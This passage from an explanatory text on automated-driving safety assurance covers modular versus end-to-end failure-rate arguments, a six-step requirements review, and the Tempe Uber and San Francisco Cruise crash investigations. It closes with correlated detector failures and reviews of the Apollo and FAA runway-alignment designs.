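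Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare how many examples engineers need to measure the failure rate of an end-to-end system and of a system built from parts. To distinguish an end-to-end system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures. In a system built from parts, a crash may require several failures at once. If three parts each fail once in a million examples, and earlier failures make each later one at most 1.1 times as likely, all three fail together with a probability of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can estimate each part's failure rate from a few million examples without ever observing a complete failure.

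The whole argument depends on the factor of 1.1. Two parts that each fail once in a million examples should fail together about once in 10¹², so checking the factor directly would take around 10¹² examples. An end-to-end test of the pair would need just as many, while a few million are enough to establish each part's rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the factor as prior knowledge, which is plausible for a camera and a radar in clear weather but less so for two detectors trained on the same labels.

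The better argument in *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) for adding an object output to an end-to-end network is that it helps the network learn about rare objects. An agricultural vehicle, for example, appears at the side of the road far more often than directly in front of the car. A network that learns only from driving commands gains little from the vehicle at the roadside, because the driver doesn't react to it, whereas a detector learns from both cases. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that this is the real reason for adding the output, though they concede that an object list limits what a system can represent.

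The same essay estimates how long it takes to remove rare failures by retraining. It supposes 1,000 kinds of failure, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The expected time to fix 900 of them is a little over six years, compared with about three at a steady one a day, because new kinds turn up more and more slowly as developers fix the others. Developers of a separate detector face the same delay if they rely on the same process.

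Theory does not settle the dispute. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), which is not about driving, shows that the number of examples a learner needs does not grow with the number of steps if it sees the correct intermediate steps, but can grow in proportion to the number of steps if it sees only final answers. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs cases in which the final answer is easier to learn than the steps. Driving could include both kinds of case. Lane keeping may be of the second kind, since a car can stay in its lane without knowing the exact position of every parked vehicle.

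The disagreement with Elluswamy is about one term in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound, the probability that the system fails even though every part works as specified. They give a burst tyre as an example of such a failure and assume that the probability is close to zero. The skidding car is another example if a detector reports its position and speed correctly and the planner follows its rules, but the self-driving car still fails to slow down in time.

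## Checking whether the derived requirements add up to the safety goal

Before the car goes on the road, a reviewer looks for cases like the burst tyre and the skidding car. The reviewer checks whether the safety goal follows if every component meets its derived requirement and every assumption holds. Component tests cannot show this, because they check only whether each component meets its requirement.

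### Requirements that are met and still not enough

In the first braking example, a car drove at 50 km/h on a dry road and took ten images a second. Suppose its parts have these requirements:

- The detector reports a pedestrian from 21 metres on and misses at most one of any five successive images.
- The tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in a row.
- The planner and brakes respond within 0.3 seconds of the confirmation.

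The detector reports a pedestrian at 21 metres and again in the next image, misses the pedestrian in the third, and reports the pedestrian in the next three. The detector has met its requirement, but the tracker restarts its count after the miss, so it confirms the pedestrian after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2. The car travels 4.2 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds and hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

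The 21-metre detection distance is based on three detections in a row. The one-in-five rule comes from the crossing case, where a later component ignored single missed images. Each number made sense in its own derivation, but together they allow a collision. Engineers could raise the detection distance to about 25 metres or let the tracker tolerate one miss.

### A review in six steps

1. List the assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down as assumptions, such as an attentive driver or a correct map. For each one, ask what the car does if it is false.
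2. Find the origin of each number. Somebody calculated it, measured it, copied it or judged it to be reasonable. A copied number needs the frame rate, speed and tracker of the system it came from.
3. Look for hazards with no requirement. In a table with one row per hazard and one column per requirement, an empty row is a gap. The crossing case would have an empty row for unnecessary braking.
4. Test every claim of independence, whether between successive frames, between two detectors or between a driving policy and its checker. Count how often both fail together and compare the result with the product of their failure rates.
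5. Inject permitted errors. Simulate the whole car with several components at their limits at once, and use the worst pattern of errors that the wording allows.
6. Repeat the review after a change. After retraining, measure the error rates and test independence again. After a change to the planner or the brakes, derive the numbers again.

The first three steps need only documents and people who know the system, so it makes sense to do them before paying for simulation. No review can show that the list of hazards is complete, which is why the crash-rate budget had a residual term.

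### Tempe, 2018

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs the Uber crash in Tempe from the car's own data. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, and the test car approached at about 44 mph. Its software changed its mind about her repeatedly:

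| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Along the next lane and not moving in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
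| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. With no history, it usually treated her as standing still. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane for long enough, it assumed she would follow that lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

A requirement on detection distance would not have caught this. The radar detected her when the car was roughly 108 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and was allowed to build up to that over 1.4 seconds, so it needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have started braking as late as two seconds before impact.

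According to the NTSB, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings. A list of assumptions should have exposed this, since the car was being tested on ordinary city roads. Gauerhof and colleagues make a similar assumption in the crossing case, but they state it, so a reviewer can reject it or restrict where the car drives.

The loss of tracking history was a fault in how the parts worked together, and error injection could have found it. Engineers would simulate a person crossing the road, keep her measured position correct, and change her classification every second or so. A requirement that limits only misses and position errors allows these changes in classification.

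To avoid braking for false alarms, the software also held back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It recognised this emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds for braking. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. A table of hazards and requirements would have shown that the delay used up time needed for stopping.

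The design relied on the operator during that second but did not alert her when it began. She was looking down then, as she had been for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB names her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Both findings concern the untested assumption that a person watching an automated car will step in when needed.

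Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim about a crash it already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

### San Francisco, 2023

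On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. After a side impact, the car was meant to stop in the outermost lane, but if the software had identified the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map.

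The dragging stemmed from an error in the person's recorded position. A better pedestrian classifier would not have prevented it, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. Exponent therefore rules out the unstable classification as a contributing factor. The crossing case permits position errors of 50 centimetres, enough to move a person's recorded position from in front of a car's corner to beside it. If engineers had injected such errors into simulated collisions, they might have seen the car drive off.

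The larger gap was in the hazard analysis. Requirements derived from braking distances cover people ahead of the car but not someone underneath it. STPA, the method for identifying when each command would be unsafe, should reveal this hazard when applied to the command "pull over", which is unsafe when a person may be under the car. Engineers could then derive a requirement that the car stay where it is after an impact until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby.

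Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues for much the same rule, plus a short wait for remote staff to connect. In the crash, they connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. The assumption that pulling over lowers the risk is reasonable after a flat tyre, but much less so after hitting somebody.

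Her legs were in view of the car's cameras throughout, but the software detected them briefly and didn't track them. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, according to Koopman, so this was the kind of hazard SOTIF covers.

Exponent is less convincing on the first impact. It calculates that the car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane. The actual request came at 0.25 seconds. Yet Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the other driver hit her. That happened 2.9 seconds before contact, so the car would have had 2.1 seconds to react and still avoid her. The software had checked whether the pedestrian or the other driver would cross the car's path,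 but not whether they would collide with each other.

### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian

A second detector seems likely to protect against such gaps. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems used the same frequencies. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

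A second detector helps less the more often it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose each misses 1 object in 1,000, and the car responds if either detects an object. The next table compares independent misses with the case where a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as darkness or a gap in the training labels.

| | Independent | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss through the shared cause | 0 | 100 in a million |
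| Both miss by coincidence | 1 in a million | 0.81 in a million |
| Total | 1 in a million | about 101 in a million |

When the two detectors share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses about 100 times as often as it would if their misses were independent. The second detector then cuts the miss rate by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Eliminating all the misses they don't share would barely help, since the shared ones would remain.

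A test on 100,000 labelled objects can reveal this much sharing. One detector misses about 100 of them. The other also misses about 10 of those 100 if a tenth of the misses are shared, but probably none if the two detectors are independent. Showing that they are nearly independent takes far more data. To keep the total below two in a million, the detectors can share at most about one miss in 1,000, and checking that takes several million objects with reliable labels. The pair also produces nearly twice as many false alarms as one detector, so the limit on ghost braking needs checking again.

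### Two reviews of designs

Engineers can find unmet safety requirements by reviewing a design before anyone drives the car. In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara and colleagues identified 58 safety requirements for using Apollo, the open-source driving software, on a Dutch highway and found that its design met 38. The design met all the requirements for conventional software but failed most of those specific to machine learning. Even if it had met all 58, a reviewer would still have to check whether they were enough to achieve the safety goal.

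Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that question in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their hypothetical aircraft uses three cameras to line itself up with the runway after touchdown. For each camera, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A flight management system combines the three results and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system gets the most demanding assurance level, DAL A.

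Paul and colleagues organise the safety argument around three properties. The written requirements must capture what the people responsible for the system want, the implementation must meet those requirements, and anything in the implementation beyond them must do no unacceptable harm. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that it has never seen. Although nobody expects a network to be perfect, they count this as a failure condition if it can contribute to a higher-level failure. The network cannot detect such an error itself, so they require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for 10 cycles in a row.

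The six steps find several gaps in this example:

- The printed requirements tell the network to calculate the heading but set no limit on its error. None of them asks for the distance from the centre line, although the aircraft needs it to steer.
- Nothing explains the 10 cycles or how long a cycle lasts. If it matches the one image per second in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres before the announcement.
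- If two inputs happen to agree in every tenth cycle, the count starts again and the announcement never comes.
- If two networks make the same mistake, the inputs do not all disagree.

The last gap matters most at night. The network's combined squared error was 15.7 on test images taken in the dark, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. The training images came from a single simulated camera on the right wing, so they give no evidence of how the networks for the nose and the left wing would behave.

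Paul and colleagues present their failure conditions as examples and concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. They also leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network, which a risk budget would need. Their plans for the aircraft include a version in which no human supervises the autopilot, but the requirement does not specify who or what must act on the announcement.
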